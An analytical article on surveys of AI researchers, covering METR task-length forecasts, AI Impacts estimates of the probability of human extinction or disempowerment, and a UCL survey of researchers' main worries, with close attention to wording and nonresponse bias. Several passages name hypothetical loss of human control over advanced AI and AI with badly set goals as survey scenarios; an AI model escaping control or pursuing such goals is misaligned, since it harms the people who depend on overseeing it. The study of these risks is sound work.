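Wave 8 asked experts to forecast the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, as measured by the organization METR. Task length is the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best model could do 90-minute tasks, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching eight hours by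 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. As of December 2026, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though their success rate on those tasks may be below 80%.

The biggest development since the early waves was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which bears on the panel's Millennium Prize question. Optimists on the panel had cited Google DeepMind's claim to be close to solving another prize problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Skeptics had cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. For the forecast to resolve as "yes", the Clay institute must report a solution. If people solved the problem with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution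 was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

If the proof qualifies, the median forecast of 20% by 2030 has a Brier score of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50%. The upper-quartile forecast was 50%, and the lower-quartile forecast of 10% would score 0.81. A single event isn't enough to show that 20% was unreasonable.

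These cases all concern programming or mathematics, and most of the panel's forecasts have not reached their deadlines. Strict criteria can also exclude events that seem close to the forecast. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after Wave 9 closed, the U.S. government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

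A longer record would show which panelists forecast best, but it may not show whose long-term views to trust. Murphy and colleagues report that in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with long-term beliefs. The best short-term forecasters disagreed about the distant future as much as everyone else did. The new panel can test this more precisely when many more of its questions resolve in 2027 and 2030.

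## The probability researchers give to human extinction or disempowerment

Surveys can show only what researchers believe about the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check a forecast that came true. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 included two kinds of question on the subject. One is about the overall effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from extremely good to extremely bad. The other, which has three versions, is directly about human extinction or disempowerment.

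### Five outcomes of HLMI

For the first question, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and asked how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be "in the long run". Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes. Only the best and worst outcomes came with examples, "rapid growth in human flourishing" and "human extinction".

In 2023, every respondent received the question, and 2,704 answered it. The table combines results from AI Impacts for all three surveys.

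| Outcome | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

The means in each column add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but the medians don't, because the middle answer for each outcome usually comes from a different person.

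The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three surveys. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2% in a separate 2019 survey, which used a less demanding definition of human-level machines.

The median was stable between 2022 and 2023, but the distribution of answers changed. In 2022, 25% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of zero, and 48% gave it at least 10%. In 2023, 38% gave it at least 10%. With this many respondents, a drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered this question, compared with nearly everyone in 2023, so part of the drop may reflect differences in who reached the question.

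### Three versions of the extinction question

After the 2016 survey, Katja Grace, who leads the series, came to think that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, since respondents might have had lesser disasters in mind. In 2022 she added two versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and in 2023 she added a third. The versions differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit.

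| Version | Cause | Time limit | Answers, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 149 | 1,321 | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 162 | 661 | 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100 years | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | – | 655 | – | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

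The survey software randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. In 2023 about half of the respondents got the general version and a quarter got each of the others. In all, 95% of respondents answered the version they got. Grace thinks this design explains why readers often see the 655 answers to one version and wrongly conclude that most respondents skipped the subject.

Across the 2023 questions about catastrophe, including the outcome question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. At one point the paper describes the answers to the extinction versions as "greater than" 10%, but this must be a slip, because if 51% had given more than 10% in the loss-of-control version, its median would be above 10%. The wording affects the result because so many people answer exactly 10%.

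### Why the median is 5% and the mean 16%

In the general version, the mean is more than three times the median. This can happen when a few people give much higher answers than the rest. Suppose ten people answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5%, because the two middle answers are both 5%. The mean is 16.3%, and 12 of those 16.3 points come from the two highest answers. If the person who answered 80% had answered 30% instead, the mean would be 11.3% and the median would still be 5%.

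The real answers must be distributed similarly. Half of the 1,321 respondents gave 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half must contribute at least the remaining 13.7 points, which means their answers average at least 27%.

The median of 5% describes a typical researcher, since at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less. It doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against this misreading because it would make the result sound much less alarming. The mean, like the averaged curve behind the HLMI dates, reflects the beliefs of a respondent picked at random.

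AI Impacts' best-known figure for extinction or disempowerment is a median. If AI Impacts summarized this risk the same way it summarizes the HLMI dates, its figure for the general version of the question would be 16%.

The median is better for describing opinion in the field, because a few extreme answers can't move it. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe has more reason to look at the mean, since the minority who give high probabilities might be right. But the mean also rises when people answer 50% to mean they have no idea, and even those who answer 5% may not mean it literally.

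Another weakness of the median is that it can jump suddenly, because people answer in round numbers. Few respondents say 7% or 8%, so the median stays at 5% until half of them give at least 10%, and then it doubles.

### A narrower question with a higher median

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Terrorists might also use AI to design a virus, for example, while the AI did exactly what they told it to. The general version covers every such route, so for any one person

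P(catastrophe through loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI advances)

In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability of human extinction or disempowerment was 10% when the question specified loss of control of AI and 5% when it asked about AI advances in general. The broader question should have had a median at least as high, since random assignment should have produced groups with similar beliefs. Each respondent answered only one version, so the inconsistency is between the groups and not within any one person's answers.

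Much of the apparent size of the gap comes from respondents answering in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of one group and 51% of the other gave a probability of at least 10%, and that four-point difference was enough to put one median at 5% and the other at 10%. Two random groups of these sizes would differ by that much about one time in ten even if they held the same views. AI Impacts offered much the same explanation in 2022, when the groups were far smaller.

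Chance is a less convincing explanation now that the same pattern has appeared twice. There is also a 3.2-point difference between the 2023 means. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 25 points, chance would typically produce a difference of only about one point between groups this large.

AI Impacts also suggested the representativeness heuristic as an explanation. This is people's habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a picture in their minds. A machine that escapes human control and destroys humanity is a familiar picture, while "future AI advances" doesn't suggest any particular event. If this is the reason, the loss-of-control answers may be too high. But they may instead be better considered, if respondents to the general version overlooked the danger that the other version named.

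Respondents may also have made no mistake, if they read the loss-of-control version as "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is that to cause extinction or disempowerment?" This probability can easily be higher than the general one because it assumes that humans lose control. AI Impacts could rule out the confusion by asking separately how likely humans are to lose control and how likely a catastrophe would be if they did. Without such a test, it is fairer to report medians of 5% to 10%, depending on the wording, than to choose either number.

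The answers to the version with a time limit, by contrast, are consistent with those to the general version. A catastrophe within 100 years can't be more likely than one at any time, and the mean answer was somewhat lower (14.4%, compared with 16.2%). This suggests that respondents place about nine tenths of the risk within the next century. Grace uses the same logic to combine the versions. Anyone who sees at least a 5% risk within 100 years, or from loss of control alone, should see at least a 5% risk overall, so she concludes that the median researcher does.

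### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

A researcher who answers 10% may mean a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse, and there is no way to tell which from the answer. Grace explains that she wanted to cover every scenario that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. The word "similarly" limits disempowerment to a loss of power as permanent and severe as extinction. AI Impacts gave no examples, so respondents had to decide whether to count cases such as a world in which people live comfortably but machines permanently make every important decision.

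Grace acknowledges some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total probability. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about problems other than extinction. This would fit with the University College London survey, in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. She adds that someone asked about extinction might think of an engineered virus, while someone asked about disempowerment might think of governments and companies gradually handing decisions to machines.

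Shortening the result to "a 5% chance of human extinction" therefore overstates it. In Ezra Karger and colleagues' 2022 study, AI experts did give a median estimate for extinction alone, which was 3%. But that estimate only covered the period to 2100 and came from a different, much smaller group, so comparing the two medians doesn't show how much of the risk is disempowerment.

### What respondents had to assume

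Only the outcome question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. In the extinction versions, people who doubted that it would ever arrive could lower their answers accordingly. If E stands for extinction or disempowerment and H for the arrival of HLMI, then

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

where P(E | H) is the probability of E if HLMI arrives. For example, someone might give HLMI an 80% chance, see a 10% risk of catastrophe if it arrives and a 1% risk if it doesn't. That person's answer to the general version should be 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 8.2%, which is lower than the 10% they would give if told to assume HLMI.

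In 2023 the difference between the averages was reversed. Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9% with the assumption, and gave extinction or disempowerment a mean of 16.2% without it. Differences between groups can't explain the result this time, because the people who got the general version also got the outcome question. Many of them must have given a higher number the second time.

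Some respondents may have had consistent reasons for their answers. A respondent who expects people to lose power but live well might count that future as disempowerment and still place it under "on balance bad", or even under one of the good outcomes. An AI system less capable than HLMI might also cause a catastrophe, which would count in the general version of the question but would not be an effect of HLMI. But this second reason could explain the whole gap only if respondents saw nearly as much danger in the weaker systems as in HLMI itself.

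The format probably matters too. Respondents dividing 100% among five outcomes have to weigh each outcome against the others, whereas the extinction versions ask only for the probability of a single catastrophe. The extinction versions also come near the end of the survey. In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, they follow a question about AI safety research and a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. Either could have brought the risk to mind, although not everyone saw every page.

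Grace and colleagues emphasize that the answers to the two kinds of question are similar, and take this as a sign that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. The medians support this interpretation better than the means do. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone can compare each person's answers to both kinds of question.

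None of the questions specified how governments and companies would respond to the danger. A researcher who answers 5% may think that AI is not very dangerous, or that it is extremely dangerous but people will act in time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) removed part of this ambiguity by adding to the general version an instruction to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".

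Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and in the 60–80% range afterward. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the instruction, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the danger and nobody answered the question without the instruction. Kestin and Soares list the self-selected audience, the preset answer ranges and more than two years of AI progress among the likely reasons their results differ from those of the 2023 survey. Randomly giving the instruction to half of a sample of researchers would show how much of their confidence depends on expecting someone to step in.

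### Optimists who see a risk of catastrophe

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought the two good outcomes of HLMI were together more likely than the two bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Of all respondents, 64% thought both extremes were possible.

About a third of all respondents were optimists who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance (0.68 × 0.48 = 33%). In the whole sample, 58% gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, so optimists made up more than half of that group.

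These views are consistent. Someone who answers 20% extremely good, 40% on balance good, 20% neutral, 10% on balance bad and 10% extremely bad is an optimist by this measure, but still sees a one in ten chance of something like human extinction. Whether that person would want anyone to build HLMI depends on how bad they think extinction would be compared with how good the good outcomes would be. AI Impacts did not ask respondents to weigh the outcomes against each other. The 68% therefore shows that most researchers think a good result is more likely than a bad one, but it does not show whether they think the risk is worth taking.

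### Differences between groups

Respondents in universities and in industry both gave a median of 5% on the versions of the question about extinction. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took theirs in North America or Europe. The group with first degrees from Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner.

Seniority made little difference to answers on the outcome question. In the whole sample, 58% of people gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, as did 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56% of those with over 10,000. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more.

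People who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. They may have understood the danger better, or they may have thought about it because it already worried them, in which case worried people may also have been more likely to reply. One table by Grace and colleagues shows a much larger gap on the outcome question, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving extremely bad outcomes more than 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little. The table must contain an error, because another in the same appendix gives both groups a median of 5%. If 71% of a group had answered more than 10%, its median would also be above 10%.

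## What researchers say worries them most

Survey organizers can ask researchers how likely a danger is, how much concern it deserves, or what worries them most. Even one person's answers to these questions can differ widely. Suppose a homeowner puts the chance of a serious fire this year at one in 500. She agrees that fire deserves substantial concern, and she pays for insurance against it. When a friend asks what worries her most about the house, she mentions the leaking roof. All three answers are sincere, and her friend could not have guessed any of them from the other two.

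The AI Impacts surveys asked for probabilities and, in 2023, for ratings of concern. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers to name their main worry, and only 3% named existential risk.

### How the London team found its respondents

O'Donovan and colleagues built their list of potential respondents from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. They collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, or computation and language, and found 165,226 authors. They chose arXiv partly because people at companies and public bodies use it too. Their list is broader than those of AI Impacts, which required a paper at a leading venue, and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects.

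In June 2024 the team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these authors, and later sent two reminders. Unlike AI Impacts, it offered no payment. By late July, 7,595 people had started the questionnaire and 5,318 had finished it. The team analyzed only finished questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which left 4,260. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of those invited.

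Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organizations, 71% had a doctorate and 81% were men. Three quarters said their job mostly involved AI. Those who said where they worked named 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The questionnaire was available only in English.

### What they wrote

The key question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand after trying topic-modeling software and finding it unhelpful. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the shares add up to about 137%. The paper lists the themes by frequency, while the table groups them by subject.

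| Subject | Themes and share of answers |
|---|---|
| How people use AI | Malicious use 10.6%, misuse 9.9%, overuse 3.3%, uncritical use 3.0%, manipulation 1.9%, fraud 0.9%, specific applications 0.7% |
| False or poor content | Misinformation 8.8%, low-quality "slop" 1.1%, telling AI from humans 0.7%, contaminated training data 0.3% |
| Work and society | Jobs 7.1%, general societal impacts 5.2%, bias 4.5%, privacy 4.0%, inequality 3.8%, loss of skills 2.3%, energy and resources 1.4%, environment 1.3%, creativity 1.0%, geopolitics 0.2% |
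| How people understand AI | Public misunderstanding 5.4%, hype 5.1%, experts' understanding 1.6%, treating AI as human 0.5% |
| How AI works | Performance 4.0%, "black box" models 3.8%, security 1.2%, transparency 0.6%, costs 0.6% |
| Who controls AI | Regulation 4.0%, concentration of power 3.9%, profit motive 3.2%, irresponsibility 3.0%, technology companies 2.1%, sources of training data 1.1%, the research community 0.9%, public participation 0.1% |
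| Advanced AI and loss of control | Alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4%, advanced AI 2.0%, lack of human oversight 1.9%, unspecified safety fears 1.6%, speed 1.6%, disempowerment 1.0% |
| Other | Ethics 2.4%, general concerns 1.7%, no relevant answer 1.5%, nothing 1.4%, slowing progress 1.0% |

Existential risk ranks 16th among the concerns, named by about 126 people. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam observes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of these answers described a particular use, so it is often unclear who would do what to whom.

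Karanam, who did most of the coding, also acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper's sample answer for "misuse" concerns a tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands", which would fit just as well under malicious use. The boundaries between categories matter more for existential risk. The sample answer for "disempowerment" predicts the "eventual disempowerment of humans", an outcome that AI Impacts put in the same question as extinction. A fear that terrorists would use AI to design a virus and kill everyone might well have been coded as malicious use. The paper doesn't report having a second person code the same answers independently, which would have shown how much the results depend on the coder.

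Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values. A generous count that combines existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment covers between 4% and 12% of answers, depending on how often one answer fell into several categories. Even at 12%, a large majority of respondents were most worried about something else.

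Some worries varied by group. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%). People who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%).

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than as a potential superintelligence. Other answers in the same survey make that doubtful, since 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI and, as Tech Brew (2025) points out, gave no time frame, so some of those who agreed may have been thinking of the distant future. But researchers who expect AGI soon can still worry most about deepfakes.

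### The same people, given a list

Respondents also selected possible negative effects of AI on people's lives from a list the team took from a British public survey. The table shows the shares Tech Brew reports next to the closest themes from the open question.

| Harm | Ticked on the list | Named as the main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77% | 8.8% |
| Personal data used without consent | 65% | 4.0% (privacy) |
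| Cybercrime | 59% | 1.2% (security), 0.9% (fraud) |
| Less social interaction | 47% | No separate theme |

The last column shows the harm each researcher named first. Those who named another harm may still be concerned about misinformation, which 9% named, or existential risk, which 3.4% named. The column doesn't show how many of them are, and a harm that few people name first may also be one that few people care about.

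Researchers' choices from the list could be compared with those of the British public, whom the Office for National Statistics had surveyed in 2023. Both groups ticked misinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime most often. Researchers' fourth most common choice was reduced social interaction, while the public's was worse customer service.

Researchers and the public differed far more about benefits. Among researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw an even balance and 9% saw more risks. Among the public, 28% saw more risks. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The benefits researchers ticked most often were access to education (75%), easier jobs (72%), access to healthcare (57%) and help with household tasks (55%). Even so, researchers consider it more important for society to debate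 the risks of AI than its benefits, according to the full report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

O'Donovan and colleagues warn that the comparison is imprecise because their sample was global and the public one was British, although UK-based researchers did not differ much from the rest. A separate survey they cite, by Luye Bao and two colleagues, found a similar difference. Of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits and 21% were simply positive, compared with 21% and 4% of the public. Public opinion may have changed since 2023. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control, but that poll covered a different country and asked different questions.

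### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues in London chose not to ask for forecasts. They object that the AI Impacts surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Sociologists of technology have argued that the people closest to a technology are usually less certain about it than those one step removed. The London team thinks that asking for a number hides this uncertainty and the differences between researchers, and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. The team also notes that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

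The way a survey asks about risk influences the answers. Researchers asked for the probability of extinction have to think about extinction, whatever else is on their minds, and their estimates can't show whether they care more about jobs.

The complaint about hidden uncertainty is less convincing. A researcher who answers 30% is expressing uncertainty, and AI Impacts has published the full spread of answers, which runs from 0% to nearly 100%. Asking researchers for their main worry doesn't show how likely they think the harm is or how sure they are. It also leaves out their other worries, which the answers to the list show they have.

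### Ratings of concern

AI Impacts did ask about dangers other than extinction. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, choosing between none, a little, substantial and extreme. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
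| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |

The other five scenarios were AI bias worsening injustice, a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, people spending less time with one another, AI with the wrong goals reducing humans' role in decisions, and people struggling to find meaning without work. According to AI Impacts, at least a third of respondents thought each scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern.

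Misinformation comes first both in this paper and on the London team's list, even though the organizers disagree about how to survey researchers. The paper's chart ranks scenarios from most to least extreme concern, and the catastrophe caused by badly set goals comes seventh. Yet at least a third of respondents rated it a serious concern, roughly ten times the share who named existential risk first in the London team's survey. The samples differ, but the form of the question probably explains much of that gap.

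Grace and colleagues admit that nobody can tell whether a high rating means that a scenario would be especially disastrous, likely, or both. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds the ratings hard to reconcile with the probabilities, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance ought to be extremely concerned about it. The ratings cover only the next thirty years, which may explain part of the discrepancy. A researcher who expects human-level machines in 2070 can consistently see a 10% risk of extinction and little cause for concern in the next thirty years. The time limit can't explain the discrepancy for researchers who expect such machines within a decade or two.

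### Why 3% and 5% are compatible

The share of researchers who name extinction as their main worry doesn't measure how likely they think it is, because each person names only one worry. For example, 100 researchers might all give extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance, the median in the AI Impacts surveys, and also all think that AI is already spreading misinformation and will soon take jobs. Asked for their main worry, three might name extinction, nine misinformation, seven jobs, and the rest something else. The share naming extinction could still be 3% if all 100 had put the chance at 20%.

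The combination is consistent but surprising. If the whole 5% were the probability of extinction, the expected number of deaths would be 400 million out of eight billion people. Anyone who ranked worries by multiplying probability by deaths would probably put extinction first. Either most researchers don't rank their worries this way, perhaps because they give more weight to harms that are near or that they can influence, or many of them don't mean the 5% literally.

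*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* found a similar mismatch within one panel. On average, its experts estimated a 21.5% chance that by 2030 dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But only 21.6% of the panel put this risk among their top three concerns. Of the 24 risks, overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity. The two rankings don't come from exactly the same people, because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their concerns from all 24.

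Two results would put the London and AI Impacts findings in real conflict. If the London respondents answered the AI Impacts question and their median was close to zero, the surveys would differ on what researchers believe, not only on what they mention first. If most people who gave extinction at least a 5% chance also said it deserved no concern, their probabilities would be hard to take seriously. AI Impacts' published data allow a partial test of the second result, because at least 1,200 people in 2023 both answered an extinction question and rated the scenario in which badly set goals cause a catastrophe.

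The worries researchers name first also depend on the setting and the date. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The London team's themes from a year earlier include nothing similar. Field and colleagues' interviews were about this subject, which must explain part of the difference, but the danger had also come to seem closer. In July 2026 the company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned that automated research could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. AI Impacts has also released results from its 2024 survey, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

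## Whether the researchers who answered represent those who did not

The findings on extinction and on researchers' main worries describe only the people who replied, and most of the researchers contacted did not. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey, and the London team's results cover about 4% of those it contacted. If the people who did not reply think differently from those who did, the results have nonresponse bias. Sending more invitations would enlarge the sample and reduce random error, but it would not reduce this bias.

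Some people invited to a survey ignore the invitation, some quit partway through, and some skip questions. Grace and colleagues report enough figures to count each group for the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

| What people did | Number | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the survey | 15,189 | 82% |
| Opened it but answered nothing | 492 | 3% |
| Answered something but did not finish | 128 | 1% |
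| Finished | 2,650 | 14% |

### How a low response rate can mislead

Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 (25%) hold some view. If 30% of those 250 reply but only 10% of the other 750 do, each group sends 75 answers. The overall response rate is 15%, and half of the respondents hold the view, twice the share among everyone who was sent the survey.

If 15% of both groups had replied, the response rate would have been the same, but the survey would have correctly shown 25%. A low response rate therefore leaves room for bias without proving that there is any. What matters is how much more likely one group is to reply than the other. If that ratio is k and a share s of respondents hold the view, the true share is

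s / [s + k(1 − s)]

In the example, s is 0.5 and k is 3, which gives 0.25. Organizers know s but not k, because they don't know the opinions of people who never replied.

### The critics' case

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk to a poll of people who had not done that analysis.

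The part of this objection about the questions themselves applies to the one on the long-run outcome of HLMI, but not to the three versions about extinction or disempowerment, which don't assume HLMI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that there should be at least one survey of whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. She later added in her FAQ that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any that mentioned extinction.

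If many researchers who share Dietterich's doubts also refuse, the survey loses skeptics and overstates concern. Objections don't always keep people away, though. The same article reports that Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it afterward. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to have their voices heard.

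AI Impacts has also received money from funders linked to effective altruism, which might put off researchers who dislike the movement. In response to the related charge that the survey is designed to please those funders, Grace writes that money for this work has been easy to find. She adds that it would be odd to spend around $100,000 on payments that reduce nonresponse bias and then introduce bias on purpose.

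Commenters argued about this at greater length under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' summary of the results on an effective altruism forum. One critic, who was sympathetic to worries about AI, suspected that many unconcerned researchers had not opened the survey. The critic pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% or 65% before they publish a survey.

### How 15% compares with other surveys

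Few surveys of scientists come near that standard. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Their preprint adds a survey of life scientists that reached 15.7%. A survey of AI researchers by Luye Bao and two colleagues had a rate of 8%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a survey that contacted authors from leading machine learning conferences in May 2024, with an invitation that revealed only that the topic was related to AI. Its response rate was 6.2%.

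The London survey's 4% response rate is not quite comparable with AI Impacts' 15%, because the London team counted only finished questionnaires with a consent form, while AI Impacts counted anyone who answered a question. Counting everyone who finished gives 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for London. The London team offered no payment, and 30% of the people who started its questionnaire did not finish it. O'Donovan and colleagues say readers can assume some self-selection, and Grace criticizes them for not reporting any attempt to measure it.

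AI Impacts' rate is therefore normal or better for this kind of survey, but that doesn't make the results representative. The forum critic made this point too, suggesting that many expert surveys may simply not be very useful. For an average answer, the error from nonresponse is

(1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

The first factor, the share of researchers who did not answer, is 0.96 at a response rate of 4%, 0.85 at 15% and still 0.40 at 60%, so raising the rate from 4% to 15% does little by itself to reduce the bias. The second factor, the difference between those who answered and those who did not, matters more, and AI Impacts' defense consists mostly of reasons to think it is small.

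### Payment, reminders and a vague invitation

In 2023 AI Impacts offered people $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to complete a survey that it estimated would take 16 minutes. It first tested the offer by comparing two groups of about 1,000 people each, one of which received it. That group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. In 2022, the first emails brought response rates of 8–9%, and repeated reminders raised the total to about 17%.

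Payment gives people a reason to reply that is unrelated to their views on AI, so it should weaken the link between opinion and replying. It can't remove that link, and it may create another imbalance, because $50 means more to a student than to a well-paid engineer. Reminders also reach people who were merely busy. If worried researchers are the keenest to take part, they should tend to reply early, so comparing early and late replies would be an easy way to test for this.

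The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, which made it hard for people to decide whether to take part based on their views on extinction. But it also named some of the organizers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys, so anyone who knew the series could guess that this one would include questions about risk. Researchers who consider forecasts of AI progress pointless could also have ignored the invitation, and they may expect human-level machines later than their colleagues do.

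Grace doubts that the organizers' names made much difference. In 2022 she sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Response rates were similar for every combination of logos. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she also changed other parts of the invitation. The mix of people who replied could also have changed, if a logo attracted worried researchers and put off about as many skeptics. Her better evidence is that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in the 2016 survey, when AI Impacts was almost unknown.

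### People who quit or skipped questions

Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end of the survey. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding questions about respondents' backgrounds, requests for written comments, and follow-ups. The most skipped question asked when AI researchers' own work could be automated, and 90% answered it. Grace and colleagues also discarded roughly 8% of the date forecasts, mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time.

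Grace works out the worst case for the extinction results. If 100 people start the survey and the five least concerned quit, the middle of the original 100 is about 47.5% of the way up the remaining 95, ranked from least to most concerned. If the least concerned 5% of those 95 also skip the extinction question, the original middle is about 45% of the way up the remaining answers. In the 2023 data, the answer at both positions is still 5%, so quitting and skipping can't have produced that year's median.

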